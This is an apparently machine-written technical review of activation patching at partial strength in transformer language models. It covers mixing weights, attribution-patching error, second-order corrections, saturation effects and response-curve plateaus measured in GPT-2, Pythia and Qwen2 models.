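# Activation patching at partial strength: how measured effects depend on the size of the intervention

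## How activation patching works and how its strength is set

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores some of the numbers it computes along the way (its activations), and inserts them into a second run on a different input. If the output of the second run changes, the inserted activations mattered. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names.

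Instead of a full copy, researchers also insert a blend of the two runs' activations or extrapolate beyond the copied value. The effect on the output often does not grow in proportion to the amount inserted.

Vig and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2020 by borrowing causal mediation analysis, which Pearl had described in 2001 as a way to trace an effect through intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of swap in 2020 and 2021 to test whether a network's internal states behave like the variables of a simple program. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version with random noise to find where the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

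### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The residual stream is the running sum of vectors at one token position. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for teaching the method to beginners, describes it as the model's running state for that token.

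Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions: a head's output at one token depends on the residual streams of that token and of earlier ones, never of later ones. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Neither kind of component overwrites the residual stream. They add to it, which Meng and colleagues write, for one token position, as

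h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) the attention output and m(l) the MLP output. These are long vectors. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) takes apart has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual vector. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final position's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

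### One patch, step by step

The example experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) takes three runs and uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A competent model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome".

In the source run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher stores the activation at a chosen site, meaning a layer, a token position and a component. In the target run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at the chosen site with the stored Eiffel Tower activation and changes nothing else. Later components take the new value as input, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out in its formal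 definition, so the change carries through to the logits. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 residual vector at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

A change of word is a coarse measurement. The usual finer one is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component that raises the logits of all city names equally leaves this number alone, so the subtraction screens out a good deal that has nothing to do with the choice between the two cities. Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs then gives a normalised effect:

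effect = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is then 5/8, or about 0.63. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the model all the way to the source answer. Values outside this range also occur, for instance when a component pushes the output away from the right answer.

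A patch can get an intermediate score without carrying any information about Paris. With a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two cities would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5.

The choice of metric can also change the shape of the curve. If the logit difference rises in a straight line from −4 to 4, the probability of "Paris" as against "Rome" follows a curve closer to a step. It starts at 0.02 and reaches 0.12 a quarter of the way along, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.88 at three quarters. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for a different reason, that probabilities cannot fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so no component could score below −0.03 on average, however harmful it was.

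### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually call the prompt whose behaviour they want to explain the clean prompt, and the altered version the corrupted prompt. They can copy a clean activation into the corrupted run and check whether the clean behaviour returns, which is called denoising, or copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and check whether that behaviour is disrupted, which is called noising. If the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one, the patch described above is denoising, and copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run would be noising.

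Noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities and can disagree about the same component. Suppose either of two heads can supply "Paris" on its own. Denoising one head restores the answer, but noising one leaves the answer intact because the other head still supplies it. If the model needs both heads, noising either one removes the answer, and denoising only one does not restore it.

### The mixing weight

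A full copy is one point on a scale. Write δ, the difference vector, for the source activation minus the target activation at the site. The researcher adds a share α of it to the target activation:

h(α) = h_target + α(h_source − h_target)

At α = 0 the target activation is unchanged, at α = 1 the source activation replaces it, and above 1 the result overshoots the source. As a two-dimensional example, let the target be (4, 3) and the source (0, 5), both of length 5. Then δ is (−4, 2), and the mixtures are:

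| α | h(α) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | (3, 3.5) | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | (2, 4) | 4.47 |
| 1 | (0, 5) | 5.00 |
| 2 | (−4, 7) | 8.06 |

The vector is shorter partway between the target and the source, and much longer beyond the source. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) applies the formula to activations carried from one model into another. It writes the α = 2 case as the source activation plus the whole of δ, so the intervention inserts the source and then subtracts the target.

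Repeating the patched run at many values of α gives a response curve, the effect as a function of α. The activation moves along δ in proportion to α, but the output may not change linearly because the later layers are nonlinear. Gradient approximations predict the effect of a full patch from the slope at α = 0, so their accuracy depends on how close the curve is to a straight line.

### What counts as full strength

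Researchers set the strength of an intervention in several ways, and α = 1 means something different in most of them. These methods also differ in whether the two ends of the path are activations that the model would produce by itself. On ordinary text, a model's activations fill only part of the space of possible vectors. An activation unlike any of these is off-distribution. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such an activation "divergent". A divergent activation does not necessarily make the results misleading, since the unusual part may not affect later layers, but it may also activate hidden pathways that play no role on natural inputs.

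The simplest choice is to mix a whole residual vector. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, do this after the first layer, at the last token, for 50 evenly spaced values of α. The model produced the vectors at both ends, α = 0 and α = 1, on actual prompts. Some of the prompt pairs differ only in the last word, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", so α = 1 reproduces the source run exactly. They also sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts. For these, α = 1 puts the source vector at the end of a different prompt, and later attention layers still use that prompt's earlier tokens. No prompt names a building halfway between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so the model may never produce the vector at α = 0.5 on any text.

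Mixing the output of one component is a narrower intervention. Call that output c, and let r stand for everything else in the residual stream at that point. The patched stream is

r_target + c_target + α(c_source − c_target)

which at α = 1 comes to r_target + c_source. The head or MLP output is one that the model produced in the source run, yet the sum combines a source part with a target remainder, and neither prompt gave rise to that sum. A full-strength patch is therefore already a mixture, even though nobody chose a fractional α. If the component's output varies independently of the rest of the stream on natural text, the combination may look quite ordinary. If the two normally go together, it will not.

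Some researchers insert an average instead of a single recorded output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, take a head's mean output over clean prompts that list antonyms such as hot and cold, and insert it while the model processes prompts with scrambled pairs such as house and cold. At full strength, the head's output is this average, which may differ from its output on every individual prompt.

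Patching several components together also changes the strength of the intervention. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that jointly patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as summing the single-layer effects, so the effects of separate patches do not simply add up.

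A patch can also cover only a subspace, that is, some of the directions within a vector. Grant and colleagues write the full-strength version as

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A h_target + D A h_source)

The matrix A converts the activation to new coordinates, D keeps the coordinates to copy and sets the rest to zero, and A⁻¹ converts the result back. I is the identity matrix. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns A by training. For a partial patch, the researcher adds α times the selected part of δ to the target. Setting α = 1 copies the selected coordinates in full and leaves the others at their target values.

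With the vectors from the table, copying only the first coordinate gives (0, 3) and copying only the second gives (4, 5). Their lengths are 3 and 6.4, although both originals have length 5. Grant and colleagues use a disc to prove that combining coordinates from two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and take one point at its right-hand edge and another at its top. Combining the first point's first coordinate with the second point's second coordinate gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough pairs, some combinations also fall outside nearly any other shape, except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. A subspace patch therefore starts from a natural activation at α = 0 but often produces an unnatural one at α = 1.

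Other experiments have no particular source activation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the difference between the activations for two opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream during other runs. A mean-difference vector averages such differences over many examples. At α = 1 the researcher adds the average difference once, and the result depends on the target activation's starting value. Only the unmodified activation, at α = 0, is guaranteed to be natural. Grant and colleagues compared activations before and after a mean-difference intervention and found that the two sets were further apart than natural activations are from one another.

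The unit of α can be even more arbitrary. Opiełka and colleagues add α times a sum of average head outputs, without subtracting anything, and choose the α that works best for each model. The size of one unit therefore depends on how many heads are in the sum.

Spherical interpolation deals with the shrinking in the table. A straight line between two vectors of equal length cuts through the inside of the sphere on which both lie, and at the midpoint the length falls to cos(θ/2) of the original, where θ is the angle between them. That is a loss of 3 per cent at 30 degrees and 29 per cent at 90. *nGPT* (2024) gives the formula for following the surface instead:

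slerp(a, b; α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] b

For the example vectors, the midpoint becomes (2.24, 4.47), which has length 5, instead of (2, 4). When the two vectors differ in length, the method also needs a rule for setting the length. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 project on GPT-2 Large, interpolates the direction along the sphere and the length in a straight line, so both ends are recorded activations and α = 1 is a full patch. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), which blends vectors inside a different type of language model, keeps the length of the starting vector, so the end of the path has the source's direction but not its length.

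It is less clear whether the shrinking matters in practice. Janiak and colleagues expect most straight-line mixtures to stay close to the sphere, because the space has so many dimensions. In the *Activation plateaus* project, however, the length did dip, around the point where the output changed fastest. The difference between straight and spherical paths is limited because both pass through the same directions, though at different speeds, and each attention or MLP layer in these models rescales its input before using it. But when the residual vector is shorter, whatever the next layers add still has more relative weight.

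Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, start from a real activation and rotate it along a spherical path by up to 180 degrees, to the opposite point of the sphere. In their straight-line version, α = 1 means that the added vector is as long as the activation itself. Neither path ends at an activation the model has produced, so their α = 1 is not comparable with a full patch.

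Meng and colleagues' version of causal tracing has no α. They add Gaussian noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens and then restore one clean internal state at full strength. The adjustable quantity is the size of the noise, which they set at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, this noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the residual vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of the loss. With noise of one standard deviation, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was so small that the effects of single states were hard to see. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still use the factor of three,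 on architectures unlike GPT-2.

With zero noise the input is a natural prompt, but increasing the noise does not move it towards another prompt, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should finish with "Mary". Certain heads in the model give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", these heads favoured "John" in the same way. When noise was added to that token instead, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the activations of the earlier heads that steer this attention. The normalised effect was 1.04, a full recovery, after the name swap, but 0.49 after the noise. This is the sort of difference one would expect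 if the noisy run no longer used the mechanism under study, though Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model.

Experiments at partial strength have to determine how the effect changes with the patch strength α. It may rise in proportion to α, stay flat and then jump, or level off before the full patch. The experiments also have to determine whether the effect comes from the computation the model performs on natural inputs or from its reaction to an activation it would never have produced.

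## What theory predicts about effect size at partial strength

Let Y be the number that a researcher reads off the model's output, such as a logit difference. Treat Y as a function of the activation at one site, with the prompt and everything upstream of the site fixed and every later layer free to respond. The effect of a patch at strength α is then

E(α) = Y(h_target + αδ) − Y(h_target)

E(0) is zero, and E(1) is the effect of a full patch. Normalising the effect does not change the shape of the curve.

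### The slope at zero

As α increases, the effect changes at the rate

E′(α) = ∇Y(h_target + αδ) · δ

The gradient ∇Y lists how fast Y changes with each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. At α = 0, the gradient can be computed from the unpatched target run alone. If the curve were straight, this initial slope would equal the full effect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes using the slope to estimate the full effect, and the method is named after the paper.

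Researchers accept an estimate because it takes less computation than activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every site, while the estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model, because the backward pass gives the gradient at every site. Nanda calculates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 when patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Models have far more neurons than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron sites in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

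Nanda takes the gradient in the corrupted run (denoising), while Kramár and colleagues take it in the clean run (noising). If a patch at α = 1 reproduces the source run exactly, the two gradients give the slopes at opposite ends of the same curve. When only a single head is patched, they give slopes on two different curves, because the rest of the residual stream differs between the runs.

### Curvature and the full effect

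The next term in the expansion describes how the slope itself changes:

E(α) = αg + α²q + remainder, with g = ∇Y · δ and q = ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Y at the target activation. The curve levels off if q and g have opposite signs and steepens if they have the same sign. For example, with g = 1 and q = −0.4, a half-strength patch has an effect of 0.4 and a full patch has an effect of 0.6, so half the strength gives two thirds of the full effect.

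*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) bounds the remainder for a full patch by L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast H can change along the path. At strength α, this bound is multiplied by α³. When the remainder is small, attribution patching has an error of about α²q. A quarter-strength patch then has one sixteenth of the full patch's absolute error and one quarter of its error relative to the estimate. A gradient estimate can therefore be accurate for weak patches but inaccurate for the full patch.

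There is also an exact relation, which needs no small terms:

E(1) = ∫₀¹ E′(α) dα

The full effect is the average slope over the whole path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) bases the method of integrated gradients on this fact. The method divides a change in a network's output among its input features by multiplying each feature's change by its average gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the real one. These shares add up to the total change, a property called completeness. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends the calculation from inputs to an intermediate layer. Along δ at a single site, the shares add up to the effect of a full patch. In practice, the integral is approximated with a finite number of samples, so the result depends on how many there are and where they lie on the path.

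*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that networks with sharp corners may lack the continuous gradient that the definition assumes. Crossing a corner at a single point doesn't affect the integral, but a path can also run along a crease. For example, the function max(x, y) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The curve is straight when δᵀHδ is zero along the whole path. In that case E(α) = αE(1), and attribution patching is exact. This happens when everything between the site and Y is linear in the direction δ. If the attention weights stay fixed, an attention head's output is linear in the value vector, the content that the head copies from a token, but later layers may still bend the curve.

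### Three curves that bend

Many networks use the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an effect may appear only above a threshold strength. Suppose Y = ReLU(2α − 1), so the input is −1 in the target run and 1 in the source run. The effect is zero up to α = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1 at α = 1. Attribution patching predicts a full-strength effect of 0 because the slope at α = 0 is 0, and adding the second-order term doesn't change this because it is also 0. Sampling the slope at the midpoints of four equal intervals, α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, gives 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average to the correct effect, 1.

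The shape of the predicted effect depends on the metric. If increasing a patch's strength moves the logit difference between two answers linearly from −4 to 4, the probability of the first answer, counting only those two, follows the step-like curve described above. The log of that probability, another common metric, rises fastest at first and then levels off.

| | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability |
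|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect | 8 | 0.96 | 4.0 |
| Share of the full effect at α = 0.25 | 25% | 10.5% | 47% |
| Attribution-patching estimate | 8 | 0.14 | 7.9 |
| Estimate with the second-order term | 8 | 0.69 | 7.3 |

The activations are identical in all three columns. A researcher measuring probability would conclude that a quarter-strength patch had little effect, while one measuring log probability would conclude that it had almost half the effect of a full-strength patch. Attribution patching would give an estimate about a seventh of the true effect for probability and twice the true effect for log probability.

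Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution has moved from the unpatched one, is an extreme case because its slope at α = 0 is zero for every site in the model. This follows because the divergence is zero in the unpatched run and never negative. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, both point out that attribution patching fails with this metric because of this zero slope. Close to α = 0, the divergence usually grows with α². If it did so up to full strength, a quarter-strength patch would have about 6 per cent of the full effect.

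**Normalisation.** Straight-line mixing shortens the vector, to 0.71 of its original length at the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length. This can make the effect nonlinear in patching strength, because most designs rescale the vector before each layer, dividing it by a quantity roughly proportional to its length. Suppose the target is (1, 0), the source is (0, 1), and a later layer divides the mixture by its length. The table gives the second coordinate alone and the second coordinate minus the first, two quantities which that layer might then read.

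| α | Length before rescaling | Second coordinate | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.32 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without rescaling, both columns would rise in equal steps. With rescaling, the second coordinate levels off towards the source, and the difference rises fastest in the middle. Both columns have an initial slope of 1, which attribution patching uses to predict the full effect. This prediction is exact for the second coordinate even though its curve is not straight, so agreement between attribution patching and a full patch does not show that intermediate strengths have proportional effects. For the difference, the full effect is 2, so attribution patching predicts half of it.

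Kramár and colleagues describe a remedy from Nanda, which is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. In this example, the remedy gives the right full effect for both columns because the source and the target have the same length, but it still gets the effects at partial strength wrong. They expected it to help most with patches to the residual stream but left the test to future work. Patching the output of one head changes the total length much less, because that output is usually a small part of the stream.

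### Saturation and cancellation

An attention head scores each token it can read by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with that token's key vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, which determine how much the head takes from each token. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, that token's weight depends on its score through the same S-shaped function that turns a logit difference into a probability. Suppose a patch lowers the token's score, relative to the others, from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. Extrapolating from the slope at the start gives a drop of only 0.02, because the softmax hardly responds near a weight of 1. Halfway through the patch, the weight is still 0.88.

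MLP neurons saturate on one side. GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, outputs almost zero for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron whose input starts well below zero contributes almost nothing until the patch has raised its input most of the way to zero. The neurons in a layer become active at different values of α, so their summed output can follow a much smoother curve than any single neuron's. If many become active at about the same α, the layer's output changes abruptly there. Real models have flat stretches in their response curves when researchers mix a whole residual vector.

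The curve also depends on whether the researcher patches before or after the activation function. A full patch has the same effect either way, because inserting the source's input to the function produces the source's output. In the ReLU example, however, mixing the two inputs at half strength gives an output of 0, while mixing the two outputs, 0 and 1, gives 0.5. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the function because Y is then closer to linear.

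Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur with only mild curvature. A component may affect the output directly, by adding to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read what it wrote. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component looks irrelevant. Cancellation can also distort partial patches. If the direct effect grows as α and the indirect effect as −0.9α², the total at half strength is 0.275, nearly three times the effect of the full patch. A maximum partway along the curve therefore does not by itself show that the mixed activation has disrupted the model's computation.

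### Errors measured in language models

Nanda had already compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 small. Syed and colleagues made the comparison for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a particular later component, in a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. The attribution scores explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

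That conclusion is shaky. In an ordinary least-squares fit, an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531 imply that the two sets of scores have nearly the same spread, and that the slope is shallow because the correlation between them is weak. Their evidence from individual edges is more direct. When they moved the activation on one outlying edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the curve levelled off, so its initial slope did overstate the full effect. The other outlying edges behaved the same way.

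Kramár and colleagues tested open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one prompt pair, the model had to name the country of Barcelona in the clean run and of Beijing in the corrupted run. In the largest model, attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large true effects, often where the patch greatly changed an attention weight. They corrected this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it, which takes less than two extra forward passes. They dealt with cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute estimates. In two of the three worst cases that this repaired, the neuron's direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times its total effect, as one would expect if cancellation were the cause. They assessed only the order of the components,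 reasoning that anyone who needs effect sizes can patch the top candidates properly, so their results are little help in judging how far off the estimated sizes were.

Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to edges. They blended the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions, averaged the gradients and multiplied by each edge's difference in activation. On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, the scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching, higher than that of plain attribution patching. However, the errors were not consistently smaller, and the ranking of all edges matched the true ranking less well.

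The integral identity does not guarantee a better estimate in this case, because it holds for a path on which only the activation at one site changes, and blending the inputs changes every activation in the model. The estimate also depends on where the samples are placed, and the five points include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one. On the ReLU curve, with the clean run as target, this rule samples slopes of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 and gives 0.8 instead of 1.

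The scores were still useful for finding circuits, small sets of edges that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task while the rest carry corrupted activations. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits from plain attribution patching failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, and those from the blended gradients did not. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends did about as well as blending on every task except subject–verb agreement. This average would miss the change in a curve that is flat at both ends, such as the probability curve in the table above.

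### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang estimate q directly and add it to the slope. A second backward pass, through the gradient calculation, gives the product Hδ without building the enormous matrix H. Multiplying this product by δ gives the curvature along the patch. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly using the log probability of the correct token.

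In Pythia-410M, the median relative error of attribution patching was 4.1 per cent for attention heads (1.1 per cent with the correction), 35.2 per cent for MLP neurons patched before the activation function (11.7 with the correction), 4.3 per cent for neurons patched after it (4.0) and 45.4 per cent for whole residual vectors (13.6). The uncorrected errors fit Nanda's earlier observation that the approximation is decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for the residual stream.

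Medians over all heads include many heads that hardly matter. Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers only the five components with the largest true effects and gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task below, the model must choose between John and Mary.

| Model and task | Slope only | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten samples |
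|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the cubic remainder outweighs the quadratic term. They therefore divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². Using five steps reduced the error to 18.0 per cent. The integrated-gradients column reports results from blending one head at a time, so the identity for E(1) applies to it, but not to Hanna and colleagues' version. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients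 one head at a time would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

With enough samples, integrated gradients along a single head's path should reproduce the patch exactly, but on the Pythia name task the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 samples and 18.5 per cent with 35. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, two different methods levelled off at almost the same error, about 41 per cent. Curvature is an unlikely explanation for an error that does not shrink with more samples. The computed quantity may differ from the measured patch effect in some other way.

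The second-order method may differ from patching a single head because of how Zhang and Wang save time. They describe computing one product Hδ for all heads together and then taking each head's part of it. For head i, that part is ½ δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ, which includes terms for pairs of heads, while a patch to head i alone involves only the term with j = i.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of later layers, and not to the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. For attention heads this is plausible, since a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map and any bend must arise further on. Their case is weaker for MLP neurons. If z is the input to a neuron's activation function f, and a = f(z) is its output, the chain rule gives

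d²Y/dz² = f″(z) · dY/da + f′(z)² · d²Y/da²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by the downstream slope, and the second is the curvature of the later layers. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with f″(z) alone and found almost no correlation (0.04). The correlation could be low even if the first term dominates, because dY/da varies from neuron to neuron. Their error figures suggest that the first term does dominate. Moving the patch from before the activation function to after it removes only the neuron's own nonlinearity, and this cut the median error from 35.2 to 4.3 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 35.4 to 6.2 per cent in Pythia-2.8B.

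Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to judge when the first-order estimate is unreliable. Their reliability score, |q|/|g|, is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names (layer 4, head 11) had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, well above their recommended threshold of 0.3, and adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. In a test on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40 per cent of all components, including 89 per cent of those whose relative error exceeded 50 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

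Both g and q describe the curve at α = 0, so the score cannot detect a bend that begins at a larger α. The ReLU curve has g = 0 and q = 0. Zhang and Wang would flag it because they flag every component whose first-order estimate is zero, but a single correction would add nothing. A curve with a gentle initial slope and a jump at α = 0.7 would get a low score and pass as reliable. The researcher has to evaluate the model at intermediate strengths to find the jump.

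## Measured curves when a whole activation vector is mixed between two prompts

Researchers have looked for such jumps by moving the whole residual vector at a prompt's last token in small steps toward the vector from a second prompt. For many prompt pairs, the output hardly changes at first, then changes quickly over a narrow range of strengths, then levels off again. The flat stretches are called plateaus. Most of these experiments measure how far the model's final state moves, regardless of direction. None of the models has more than about 9 billion parameters.

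### Perturbations of GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the residual vector after the first layer by increasing angles in a random direction. They started from either a real activation or an artificial one, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. When they started from a real activation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the changed and unchanged predictions barely moved until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately when they started from an artificial one.

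The artificial vectors serve as a control for the metric. KL divergence always starts flat, so a plateau alone would be weak evidence about the model. But the metric was the same for both kinds of vector, so it cannot explain why only the real ones had a long plateau.

In the same post, Heimersheim and Mendel also compared moving from a real activation towards another real activation with moving towards an artificial one. The output changed sooner on the way to the real activation. They took this as a sign that the difference between two real activations lines up with the model's features, the properties of a text that a model is thought to represent as directions in activation space. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the post saying that he was now less confident in this result.

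*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) cast doubt on the feature-based explanation of the gap between real and artificial activations. Moving an activation towards another adds a share of the new vector and removes the same share of the old one. To avoid this removal, Lee and Heimersheim built directions by subtracting one unrelated activation from another. They tested these at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, on about 2 million tokens. At equal length, directions that removed part of the original activation had larger average effects than those that did not. When none of the directions removed it, real and artificial activations gave almost the same curve. It is unclear how the removal produced the earlier gap, since both directions in the 2024 post included it. But the gap nearly vanished without the removal, which leaves little support for the feature-based explanation.

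Every patch towards a source activation removes the target's information at the same rate as it adds the source's. A jump in the response curve could therefore mark the strength at which later layers can no longer use the target's information, rather than the strength at which they begin to use the source's. A measure of total distance would look much the same in either case.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the jump occurs. They moved 1,000 real activations towards other real activations, again after the first layer of GPT-2 small, in steps of length 0.5. They recorded the L2 (straight-line) distance between the perturbed and unperturbed vectors after the final layer, because plots of KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus. On average, this distance grew fastest at step 41, about 20.6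 from the starting activation. The two activations were about 40 apart on average, so the steepest point was roughly halfway between them, near α = 0.5. Its position varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 steps, about an eighth of the distance between the two activations.

They also built synthetic activations from directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The plateaus around these synthetic activations were less pronounced than those around real ones, even when the synthetic activations matched real ones in how often the directions occur and in the angles between them.

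### From one prompt to another

In the experiment closest to ordinary patching, Janiak and colleagues mixed the last-token vectors of two prompts after the first layer. They used five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the L2 distance d(α) between the patched and unpatched vectors after the last layer, then divided it by d(1) so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.

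One of the dissimilar pairs is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". The most probable next word is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair is flat near both ends with a sharp jump between them. The difference between the logits of the two predicted words follows a similar curve, so the jump in distance coincides with a change in the model's prediction. For the pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve is nearly straight.

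Janiak and colleagues use the term "stable regions" for areas where the output barely changes. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions and that similar prompts probably share one. The straight line is weak evidence that similar prompts share a region, because dividing by d(1) hides how much the output moved, and almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough path. Janiak and colleagues also report that similar and dissimilar pairs differ less in the larger Qwen2 models.

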